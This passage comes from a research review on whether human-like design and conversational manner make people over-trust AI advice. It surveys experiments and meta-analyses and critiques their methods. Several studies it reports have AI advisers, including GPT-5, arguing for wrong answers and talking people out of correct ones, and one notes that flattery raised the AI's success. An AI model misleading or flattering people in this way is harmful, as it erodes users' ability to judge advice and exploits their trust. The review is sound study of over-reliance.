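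The interface called both the AI and the human "an advisor", so this isn't an effect of the label. Most participants could still tell which they had talked to, including 94% of those who had talked to the AI. But the AI also argued differently, with messages about four times as long as the human ones and mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people. The closest thing to a test of the label comes from participants who talked to a human. About half of them thought they were talking to an AI, and they followed the adviser about as often as those who thought it was human (51% and 47%). These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, but the result gives no sign that seeming human made people more likely to follow the adviser.

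In the last of the five conversations, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was correct about half the time, so the results distinguish following good advice from following bad advice.

| Adviser | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

The AI's lead over human advisers was 13 points when it was right and 30 points when it was wrong. Decision-makers' ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was about 0.8 with human advisers and 0.4 with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Part of it may reflect how badly people argue for things they don't believe. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had given that answer themselves and 26% if they had not. An AI in ordinary use makes most of its mistakes without instructions to mislead, so these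 rates may not apply to everyday errors.

### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people notice when an AI adviser is unreliable. They had 420 undergraduates get advice from GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. About half talked with it, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question.

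For the fifth question, the researchers chose the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, so the table shows how often it talked people out of a correct answer they were almost sure of.

| AI's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

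Without feedback, people followed the AI with the bad record slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. They probably could not tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one.

People who received feedback clearly learned how good the adviser was in general, but this helped them little in spotting the case where it failed. The AI they had come to trust misled two-thirds of them the first time it was wrong. Giving weight to an adviser that has been right four times out of four is reasonable and would usually help across many questions, but it doesn't replace checking the answer.

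Two smaller experiments, with 123 and 128 undergraduates, used the same procedure but ended with a question people were unsure about. On that question, feedback did much less to stop people from following an inaccurate AI. After watching the AI get four questions wrong, people still adopted its answer 61% of the time, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, 89% of people adopted the AI's answer when its earlier answers had all been wrong, and 90% did when they had all been right.

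As with the statistical models of 2015, reliance started high and fell when people saw errors. In the comparison with human advisers, people followed the AI in 90% of final conversations if it had been right on all four earlier questions and in 55% if it had been right on only half. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A poor record therefore reduced reliance on the AI more, but that reliance had started so much higher that people followed an AI that had been wrong half the time about as often as a human who had always been right.

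These advisers had no face or voice, so people can over-rely on an AI without either. Manner may still matter in a text assistant. In the experiment with 420 undergraduates, conversation changed people's answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for the one-line hint, but conversation adds arguments as well as manner. Across the four experiments, an AI's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered the participant in its first message. The experiments didn't vary flattery at random, however, and people may be easier to flatter when they are already inclined to agree. GPT-5 outdid human advisers while flattering in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

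The participants earned nothing for correct answers, and people with money at stake might have checked more carefully. The questions also suited an adviser that can do calculations, an advantage a chatbot might not have when advising on a family quarrel.

### Averages over many studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. The agents included chatbots, virtual characters and robots. The meta-analysis, which uses data from 146 of the studies, finds no significant difference in trust, whether researchers measured it by questionnaire or by behaviour. The evidence that people trust the two equally is strong for behaviour but ambiguous for questionnaires. Questionnaire results also varied a lot between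 studies, so an average difference near zero could hide situations in which people trust humans more and others in which they trust machines more.

In the same studies, people saw the agents as less competent and less likeable than the humans. So people can rate a machine lower on both without relying on it less, and making it more likeable would not necessarily make them rely on it more. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap in likeability was no longer significant when the agent and the human looked alike. This hints that appearance affects liking, but it provides little evidence about whether people follow decisions.

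The best evidence for the premise comes from customer service. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) combined 354 studies that compared automated agents with employees. Customers saw the automated agents as much less human-like (a correlation of −0.60), less warm (−0.25) and slightly less competent (−0.13), and rated them somewhat less favourably on a group of measures that includes trust (−0.18). The gap in competence disappeared when the task could embarrass customers or hurt their self-esteem, perhaps because a machine doesn't judge them, and grew to −0.42 when bystanders were present.

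Miederer and colleagues' work bears on whether the machine loses because it isn't human-like. They compared two statistical models of how customers form their opinions. In one, an agent has to seem human before it can seem warm and competent. In the other, customers form the three impressions side by side. The second model fitted the data much better, and they conclude that companies may be able to make machines seem warm and competent without costly human-like design. But seeming human was more closely tied to customers' opinion of the agent (0.50) than warmth (0.19) or competence (0.23) was, which complicates this advice. That link, however, rests on only three results from 306 people. Miederer and colleagues also did not examine whether customers were right to trust the agent.

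A field experiment in Irlenbusch's survey tests presentation more directly. Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with a truck-sharing platform that used a voice chatbot to call drivers. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, drivers' response rate fell by 11%. Adding the filler sounds that people make when they speak reduced this drop by making the chatbot seem more like a social presence, even though the drivers knew they were talking to a machine. But the experiment measured whether drivers would respond and consider an order, which didn't require them to accept anything that might be wrong.

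## Trust ratings of human-like systems

In most studies of human-like trappings, people use or look at a system, then fill in a questionnaire rating how much they trust it and how human it seems. Some well-known experiments suggest that these trappings raise trust. According to *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. Natarajan and Gombolay found that human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust in a robot. The results of larger and more recent studies are less consistent.

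### Pooled results

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies, with 18,878 participants in total, on human-likeness in appearance, movement, personality and voice. Overall, human-likeness had a moderate positive correlation with trust. By a common convention, "moderate" means about 0.3, in which case human-likeness would account for about 9% of the variation in trust.

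The correlation was stronger in some circumstances than in others.

| Stronger for | Weaker for | Features that followed this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without a physical body | Robots | Appearance, movement, personality |
| Use outside organisations | Work in organisations | Appearance, personality |
| Agents in a servant's role | Agents that collaborate with people | Appearance, personality |
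| Remote studies | Studies done in person | Appearance, movement, voice |

Voice was the exception in the second row, because it was more closely tied to trust inside organisations than outside them. If these patterns apply to Clara, working in a bank should weaken any effect her face has on trust and strengthen any effect her voice has. The result in the last row may arise because people in remote studies often have little to judge the agent by except how it looks and sounds.

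*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot studies, finds that the link between anthropomorphism and trust is stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualistic countries.

A second large meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), points the other way. It combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people, each comparing how far people accepted an AI with how far they accepted a human doing the same job. On average, people accepted the AI slightly less, by 0.15 standard deviations. When the AI looked or spoke like a person, its acceptance relative to the human was a further 0.38 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for the task, the users and the AI's other features.

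That figure is uncertain, partly because it rests on only 18 of the 287 results. Without any adjustment, the difference was 0.15 and not statistically significant. With adjustment only for the AI's other features, it was 0.28, just short of significance. Li and colleagues were also comparing different experiments, and those with human-like AI may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. There is firmer evidence that people accept an AI more when they think it outperforms humans (0.48).

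The two meta-analyses may both be right, because they address different questions. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao ask whether trust in machines rises with their human-likeness, while Li and colleagues ask whether people accept a machine in place of a person. One possibility Li and colleagues raise is that when a real person is the alternative, an imperfect imitation may draw attention to what the machine lacks.

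Other reviews suggest caution about any single average. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 results and found that customers treat robots, chatbots and algorithms like humans under different, sometimes opposite, conditions. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings on agents that feel socially present as "mixed and fragmented".

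A pooled correlation is also no better as evidence of cause than the studies that go into it. If an experimenter randomly assigns half the participants to a system with a face, a difference in trust is an effect of the face. But if participants only rate human-likeness and trust, the ratings may be correlated because trusting a system makes it seem more human. Something else, such as fluent and accurate answers, may also raise both ratings, and then the extra trust would be deserved. Pooling thousands of people makes it unlikely that the correlation is due to chance, but it doesn't rule out these explanations.

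### A financial adviser called David

One large experiment measured both, so it shows how far they can differ. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, more than 90% of them from the United States, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a warm, chatty manner or a distant, procedural one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight combinations.

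Suggested prompts kept the conversations similar, and every version ended with a concrete recommendation. The researchers didn't vary how good the recommendation was. Participants filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards, without seeing how the investment would have turned out.

| Change to the chatbot | Rise in perceived human-likeness (seven-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| From a machine-like to a human-like manner | 0.29 | 0.005 |
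| From a computer image to a photograph | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| From a code to the name David | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The chatbot's manner had the largest effect on how human it seemed, and its name had no effect. A chatbot with a photograph and a name but a machine-like manner seemed no more human than one without a photograph, a name or a human-like manner.

Reani and colleagues measured cognitive trust, which concerns the adviser's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which concerns its warmth and goodwill. Neither differed significantly between the eight designs. However, people who saw the adviser as more human reported more trust in it, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

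Both results can hold because the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed. The rest came from differences between people and from noise in the ratings, so the correlations are mostly comparisons between people rather than between designs.

Reani and colleagues argue that the designs raise trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human. Going from the fully machine-like version to the fully human-like one raised perceived human-likeness by 0.57 points, and each extra point was associated with about 0.22 points more cognitive trust and 0.40 points more affective trust. If those links were entirely causal, their figures imply that the full change would add about 0.12 points of cognitive trust and 0.23 points of affective trust, on seven-point scales. With roughly 157 people per design, the experiment was more likely than not to miss effects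 that small, so the argument may be right, but only if the effect is slight. The experiment would very probably have detected a quarter-point increase in trust from a warm manner, because half the sample saw each manner.

In the study by Reani and colleagues, people who saw the adviser as more human rated its recommendation as slightly *riskier* overall, by 0.08 points for each point of human-likeness. The researchers nonetheless conclude that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by raising trust. Their model splits the overall association into two parts. The part that runs through trust contributes −0.07, since people who saw the adviser as more human had more cognitive trust, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk. Everything else contributes +0.15, which more than offsets that reduction.

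The link was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance. For them, the part that runs through cognitive trust was −0.09 and the rest was close to zero, so if human-likeness falsely reassures anyone, novices are the most likely to be affected. The study could not test whether the reassurance would be false, because all participants saw equally risky recommendations.

### A pleasant voice and a famous face

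KU News' October 2026 article *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes research led by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas. The researchers surveyed 277 people who already used a voice assistant and did not alter any assistant's design. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment. Chen also reports that perceived risk falls faster the more comfortable people feel.

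The survey can't show whether a pleasant voice makes people forget about security. That is plausible, but people who weren't worried about security to begin with are also likely to enjoy the assistant more, and may come to think of it as more of a person. The survey also left out people who had avoided voice assistants because of the risk. It did not compare users' perceived risk with how secure their devices were, so some of those who worried less may have had good reason to.

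The research on celebrity faces is stronger because the researchers changed the face themselves. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with digital twins, lifelike avatars that copy a particular person. People rated a customer-service agent as more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it looked like a celebrity, although its performance was identical. This happened whether an AI or a human controlled the avatar. An earlier conference paper, *Celebrity at Your Service*, used a digital version of the actor Hugh Jackman and found similar differences in ratings.

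The capability ratings are the most telling, since a famous actor's face is no evidence that a service can answer customers' questions. Reactions to errors matter even more for calibration. In both papers, people were more forgiving when the agent that made the mistake had a celebrity's face. A mistake is the same evidence about the service whatever face is on the screen, so when the face makes trust fall less, trust tracks accuracy less closely. This finding also runs against the idea that a human look raises expectations and makes errors damage trust more.

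However, these experiments compared famous faces with ordinary ones, and both kinds of avatar looked human. The difference therefore comes from fame, and perhaps from people's existing affection for the actor, which makes a celebrity's face more like a title or a white coat than a friendly cartoon. Forgiveness after an error also doesn't show that people would accept a wrong decision on a loan or a diagnosis.

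### Why the ratings can mislead

When the same person rates how human-like a system is and, a few minutes apart, how much they trust it, the two ratings can correlate simply because some people give high marks to everything. If this generosity accounted for 30% of the variation in each rating, the two would correlate at 0.3 even if human-likeness had no effect on trust. Meta-analyses report "moderate" correlations of this kind.

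The data on the financial adviser offer weak evidence of this. People who rated their own knowledge of finance more highly also rated the adviser as more human (a correlation of 0.26) and reported more affective trust in it (0.33). There is no obvious reason why knowing about finance would make a chatbot seem more human, but a habit of choosing high numbers would explain the link.

The wording of trust questions causes a further problem. Asking about affective trust is close to asking whether the adviser seems like a nice person, so it isn't surprising that human-likeness was tied more closely to affective trust than to cognitive trust in Reani and colleagues' data. Liking can also rise on its own. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* (Seymour, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on digital humans. Users felt more affinity for digital humans that had trouble communicating than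 for chatbots, but otherwise responded to the two similarly.

Trust ratings may still measure more than liking. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), 270 people rated an AI assistant's human-likeness, ability, benevolence and integrity, and the four scales passed the standard tests of whether they measure different things. Ability and integrity overlapped most, but scored only 0.68 on an index where 0.90 is the warning level. So people can tell a human-like assistant from an able one. But a generous rater can still give higher scores on all four scales. The paper handles this sensibly by reporting the effects of its randomly assigned interface changes separately from its model of how the ratings relate to each other.

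Mediation models, such as the ones behind the adviser and voice-assistant results, assume a causal order among these ratings, for instance that perceived human-likeness affects enjoyment, which in turn lowers perceived risk. When researchers collect all three ratings at the same time, a model with part of that order reversed can fit exactly as well, so a good fit can't establish which came first. Randomly assigning the design does not fully solve the problem, because it randomises the face people see and not how human they think it is.

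Following the same people over time provides a better test. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. Within each survey, the pattern was much like the one in the voice-assistant study. People who saw the AI as more of a social actor enjoyed it more and thought it more intelligent, and both of these in turn went with finding it more credible. But the chain disappeared when the researchers tested whether changes in one person's views led to later changes in that person's trust in what the AI told them. The surveys may have been too far apart to detect it, or too few people may have changed their minds, but the result is also what one would expect if the original pattern came from stable differences between people. Whether people mainly spoke or typed to the AI did not affect credibility through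 these routes either.

In a small experiment with 20 people per group, a difference in trust has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published small studies will be the ones that overestimated the effect, and a meta-analysis that includes them will overestimate it too. Li and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it. But their result is reassuring mainly for comparisons of AI with humans, where a preference in either direction is publishable. A finding that a face made no difference is harder to publish, and Li and colleagues included only published work from well-ranked journals and conferences.

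### What is left of the effect

The experiments that assigned a design at random had mixed results. The human-like car and the celebrity avatars raised trust ratings, but the financial adviser did not, and neither did the human-like chatbot in a ten-country experiment, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). Differences in method could explain some of the variation, since *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley, finds that definitions and measures vary widely across studies.

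The size of the effect most likely depends on what the design suggests about the system. Giving a chatbot a human name has almost no effect. A warm manner makes the chatbot seem somewhat more human and changes trust slightly, if at all. A face that people already know and admire has a larger effect, and it also makes the system seem more competent even though its competence hasn't changed. An average over all "human-like" designs hides these differences and would be a poor guide for a bank deciding what to do with Clara.

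Ratings can also differ from behaviour, and the meta-analyses found differences in opposite directions. In Li and colleagues' full model, acceptance of AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower when researchers measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes. Gelbrich and colleagues found customers who were sceptical of automated agents but still chose and bought from them as they would from a human.

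## Following and checking advice from human-like systems

The most direct evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments in which researchers change how a system is presented and record how people use its advice or whether they believe its false statements.

An early study, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, used a driving simulator. Some people rode in a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice, and others rode in a car that drove identically but had none of these. People trusted Iris more and blamed it less for a crash another driver caused. But both cars drove well, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would also have trusted Iris more when it made mistakes.

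In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues had participants take advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and the advice became less reliable as the session went on. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. The researchers called this "trust resilience", and it is useful if people would otherwise abandon a good system after one mistake. But when an adviser is getting worse, trust ought to fall, and human-like features that slow the fall make trust less calibrated.

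### Staking money on a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues at Google Research ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked them what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the model understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

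The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot for a second study. The human-like design had a human emoji, a local name such as Alex, informal language and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies. Each design had a sociable version and an unsociable version. The sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable one kept to the facts. The second study had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They chatted about everyday topics and knew they were talking to an AI.

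People rated the most human-like version 0.386 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the least human-like one. The design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. People also sent the most human-like version more messages (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations), although some may have been answers to its follow-up questions. Ratings of its competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

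To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game for real money. Each person received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. If someone sent 50 points, the chatbot received 150. The person finished with 125 points if the chatbot returned 75, and with 50 if it returned nothing.

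The amount people sent was almost the same for the most and least human-like versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore and, with about 600 people per version, could rule out any difference as large as 0.20 standard deviations. People's reported trust did not rise significantly either. The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because people's view of the chatbot's competence did not change.

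The stake in the game measures how much goodwill people expect from the chatbot, not whether they would accept a wrong answer from it. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally would expect nothing back and send nothing, however clever or accurate the chatbot seemed. A loan officer who accepts Clara's verdict has to believe that she is right about the applicant, but could still think that she would keep all the points. The conversations were also short and by text, and nothing important depended on them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that results might differ if the chatbot had a voice or if people asked it for medical or financial advice.

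The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like versions raised reported trust, made people keener to use the chatbot again and made it seem more like a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the human-like design without the sociable manner. But these comparisons were exploratory, and with only about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if human-likeness had no effect, about five would reach significance by chance. The Japanese result is also hard to attribute to human-likeness, because even the most human-like version did not seem significantly more human to Japanese participants.

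### Faces and names on a panel of advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested human-like trappings with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants in Japan predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Each participant did one of these tasks for 50 cases. For each case, they gave a first answer, read the predictions and explanations of three AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

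In the human-like version, the advisers had photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people thought these advisers sounded more human and more readily saw intentions, emotions or a personality in them. Yet neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with most of the panel switched to its answer.

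| Task | Right advice, plain panel | Right advice, human-like panel | Wrong advice, plain panel | Wrong advice, human-like panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65% | 64% | 62% | 57% |
| Reoffending | 43% | 46% | 32% | 26% |
| Dating | 48% | 55% | 42% | 44% |

Averaged over the three tasks, people with the human-like panel followed right advice 3 points more often and wrong advice 3 points less often. Each group had only about 30 people, and the spread of the results implies a margin of error of about 8 points for right advice and 10 for wrong advice. A large rise in over-reliance is therefore unlikely, but faces and names could still have increased it by several points. Tsuchiya and Baba also reused the plain-panel group from an earlier experiment of their own and recruited new people only for the human-like panel, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

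Participants were willing to change their minds. In the income task, people with the plain panel gave up a correct answer 79% of the time when all three advisers opposed it, and 40% when only two did. Agreement among advisers is some evidence that they are right, so it makes sense to give it weight. On average, participants did not treat the advisers' faces and names, which are not evidence of accuracy, as a reason to follow their advice.

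Participants' impressions changed in ways that would have been misleading on their own. In the dating task, people rated the human-like advisers as more useful (4.2 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6) but were no more accurate with them. In the income task, people with the human-like panel felt more strongly that the decision had been their own, but they switched about as often.

### Conversation and belief in false statements

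A conversational style has had clearer effects than faces and names. As described earlier, Liao and Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot made false health information seem more credible, but they included no true information for comparison.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people, who received the same general-knowledge passages in one of three ways. A voice assistant read them aloud, a chatbot appeared to type them out, or they were laid out on a page like an encyclopedia entry. The passages on half the topics contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. Participants couldn't ask questions, so all versions gave them the same information.

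People generally believed accurate passages more than inaccurate ones, but how much more depended on the presentation. In both experiments, they were worse at telling the two apart when they heard a voice than when they read static text. With the typed-out chat, they were significantly worse than with static text in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.21). Using the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia instead of unbranded designs made no difference.

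Part of the effect of voice may arise because listeners can't go back over a sentence that sounds odd, as readers can, rather than because a voice seems human. That explanation doesn't apply to the typed-out chat, which people could reread. Both conversational versions gave people a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being. People who had that sense found the information more credible, but this is only a correlation between ratings from the same people.

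In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) gave 405 people four short health texts in Polish, two true and two false, as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum. One of the false texts promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. People could generally tell true from false, but they rated the false texts as more credible in both the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article version.

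Both a forum post, which comes from a person, and a ChatGPT answer had this effect, so it can't depend entirely on beliefs about AI. Their shared conversational format may help explain it, but people may also hold articles to a higher standard because they expect journalists to check facts. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used only two false texts, so the result could also depend partly on the particular claims they chose.

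### Warmth and the decision to check

In all these experiments on belief, people rated statements and had little reason to act on them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a small payment for accuracy. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each participant saw a chatbot's answer beside every question, with three answers right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

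Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones. They kept the facts the same but added "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and emotional words in the middle, and a friendly offer to explore the topic further at the end.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Warmth also nearly doubled the odds when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to over-reliance. Only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but the estimated effects are almost identical, so the experiment gives no reason to think that warmth matters more when the answer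 is wrong.

One would expect equal changes in the odds if people judged each answer as carefully as before but had a higher opinion of the adviser. Whether that helps depends on how often the adviser is right. These chatbots were designed to be right exactly half the time, and warmth had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Chatbots in everyday use are right more often. The researchers had planned to take all six questions from a public collection of questions that chatbots had answered badly, but found that newer models could answer most of them. On ordinary factual questions, then, a warm manner could plausibly prevent more errors than it causes.

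The researchers adjusted the estimates for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but measured both after participants had seen its answers. If warmth affected either one, adjusting for it could have made the effect of warmth look smaller or larger than it was.

The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking depended mostly on personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that they couldn't tell which answers needed checking. They searched the web more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they often misjudged which questions were hard for it and rejected many correct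 answers as a result.

People who checked the advice on a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate. Participants chose their own sources, so those who consulted other AI sources may already have been better at research. Websites also gave conflicting answers, which made the questions hard.

Liao and Sundar tested whether a system can prompt people to check its information. One group saw no verification option, a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a third had to click a button to verify the information before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click one. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with a choice clicked, and that trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw only the warning icon.

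People who click voluntarily may already have doubts, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The required button avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to use it. But every claim in the experiment was false, so any tool that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. A good verification tool should also raise belief in true claims, which this experiment could not test.

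### Human-like manner at two levels of accuracy

In the doctoral thesis *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) varied an AI's manner and overall accuracy in a location-guessing game. In the first experiment, 44 people saw 30 pictures from around the world and had 90 seconds to name each location. An AI and a human teammate usually suggested different answers. The AI was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest, while the human was right 30% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after every picture, so they could learn how accurate each teammate was.

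The AI was called Pixie and wrote warmly for half of each group, and it stated its answers in a technical style for the other half. After each picture, participants rated which teammate had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the plain AI | 61.5 | 76.8 |
| Influence of Pixie | 65.2 | 68.8 |
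| Correct answers with the plain AI | 46% | 73% |
| Correct answers with Pixie | 54% | 69% |

The more accurate plain AI had about 15 points more influence than the less accurate one, while for Pixie the difference was under 4 points. This pattern is consistent with a warm manner making people less sensitive to accuracy, which Lee and See call poor resolution. It also resembles the slower fall in trust that de Visser and colleagues found. However, the difference between the two gaps was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and each of the four groups had only 11 people.

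The data don't support Bailey's claim that people trusted the human-like AI more when it was unreliable, or the accompanying warning of overtrust. Pixie's lead over the plain AI at 60% accuracy was under 4 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). Following the AI was the best strategy in every group, since even the weaker version was right twice as often as the human teammate. Participants who copied it every time would have got about 60% right with the weak AI and 90% with the strong one. All four groups did worse than that, so on the whole they seem to have followed the AI too little.

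Pixie's answers may also have contained more information. Bailey wrote them in the same style as the human teammate's, drawing on clues that players of such games use, including architecture, languages and road signs. The plain AI gave its answer directly. A participant who reads that a sign is in Portuguese can check that claim against the picture. This could explain why people with the weak Pixie got more answers right than people with the weak plain AI.

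A second experiment by Bailey tested emojis with the same kind of task and the same two levels of accuracy. Bailey kept data from 40 participants, who each saw answers with face emojis, with object emojis such as flags, and without emojis. The emojis affected neither trust nor the AI's influence. But these ratings also did not differ between an AI that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time, so they were probably not sensitive enough to detect an effect of emojis.

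A more realistic test is under way at the University of Leeds. Talay's *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?* describes an experiment in which people choose between job candidates with help from either a human-like avatar or a basic chatbot, each at high or lower accuracy. It will record how often people follow the recommendation, how quickly they decide, and physical signs of stress such as changes in heart rate. Talay has so far described only the design.

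### Why the results differ

| Study | Human-like feature | Did accuracy vary? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice | No | More trust in a car that drove well |
| De Visser and colleagues | Avatar or person instead of a computer | Yes, it declined | Trust fell less |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Emoji, name, informal style, warmth | No | No change in the stake |
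| Tsuchiya and Baba | Faces, names, conversational tone | Right and wrong advice, 70% accuracy overall | No significant change in reliance or accuracy |
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style | No, all information false | More belief in false information |
| Anderl and colleagues | Voice or typed-out chat | True and partly false passages | Errors harder to spot, most clearly with voice |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Chat or forum format | True and false texts | More belief in false texts |
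| Yazan and colleagues | Warm wording and emojis | Right and wrong answers, 50% accuracy overall | More agreement with wrong answers, probably with right ones too |
| Bailey, first experiment | Name and warm manner | 60% or 90% | Influence depended less on accuracy |
| Bailey, second experiment | Emojis | 60% or 90% | No change in trust or influence |

The experiments that found an effect mostly changed how the system communicated, while adding a face or a name has had little effect. One explanation is that a person's reply is normally evidence of what they know, while their name is not. Someone who answers exactly the question asked has shown that they understood it, and people who understand a question are more likely to know the answer. People may judge chatbots the same way, but a fluent and relevant reply is weaker evidence from a chatbot, because it can produce one whether or not its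 facts are right.

People also expect speakers to be truthful and to mention whatever matters. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to eat at a restaurant whose hygiene grade was sometimes missing. They reacted much more negatively to the missing grade in a conversation than in an online listing, and were more likely to mention it when explaining their decision. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it. They evidently took the omission as a sign that something was wrong, as they might with a person who avoided a question.

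Another possibility is that conversation makes information easier to take in, and people tend to believe what they can process easily. This may make people more likely to believe a chatbot that turns a technical report into plain language, but it doesn't fit the results of Anderl and colleagues. Their participants found the voice assistant slightly harder to understand than static text but still more credible. They found the typed-out chat about as easy to understand as static text.

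Researchers may also have failed to find effects because they barely changed how human the system seemed. In Reani and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, adding a name made no difference to how human the adviser seemed, and adding a photograph made little. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used many features at once, but the most human-like version seemed only about 0.3 standard deviations more human than the least human-like one. If trust rises with human-likeness as much as the moderate correlation of about 0.3 in pooled trust ratings would imply, the stake should have risen by only about 0.1 standard deviations, an effect that even this experiment was too small to rule out.

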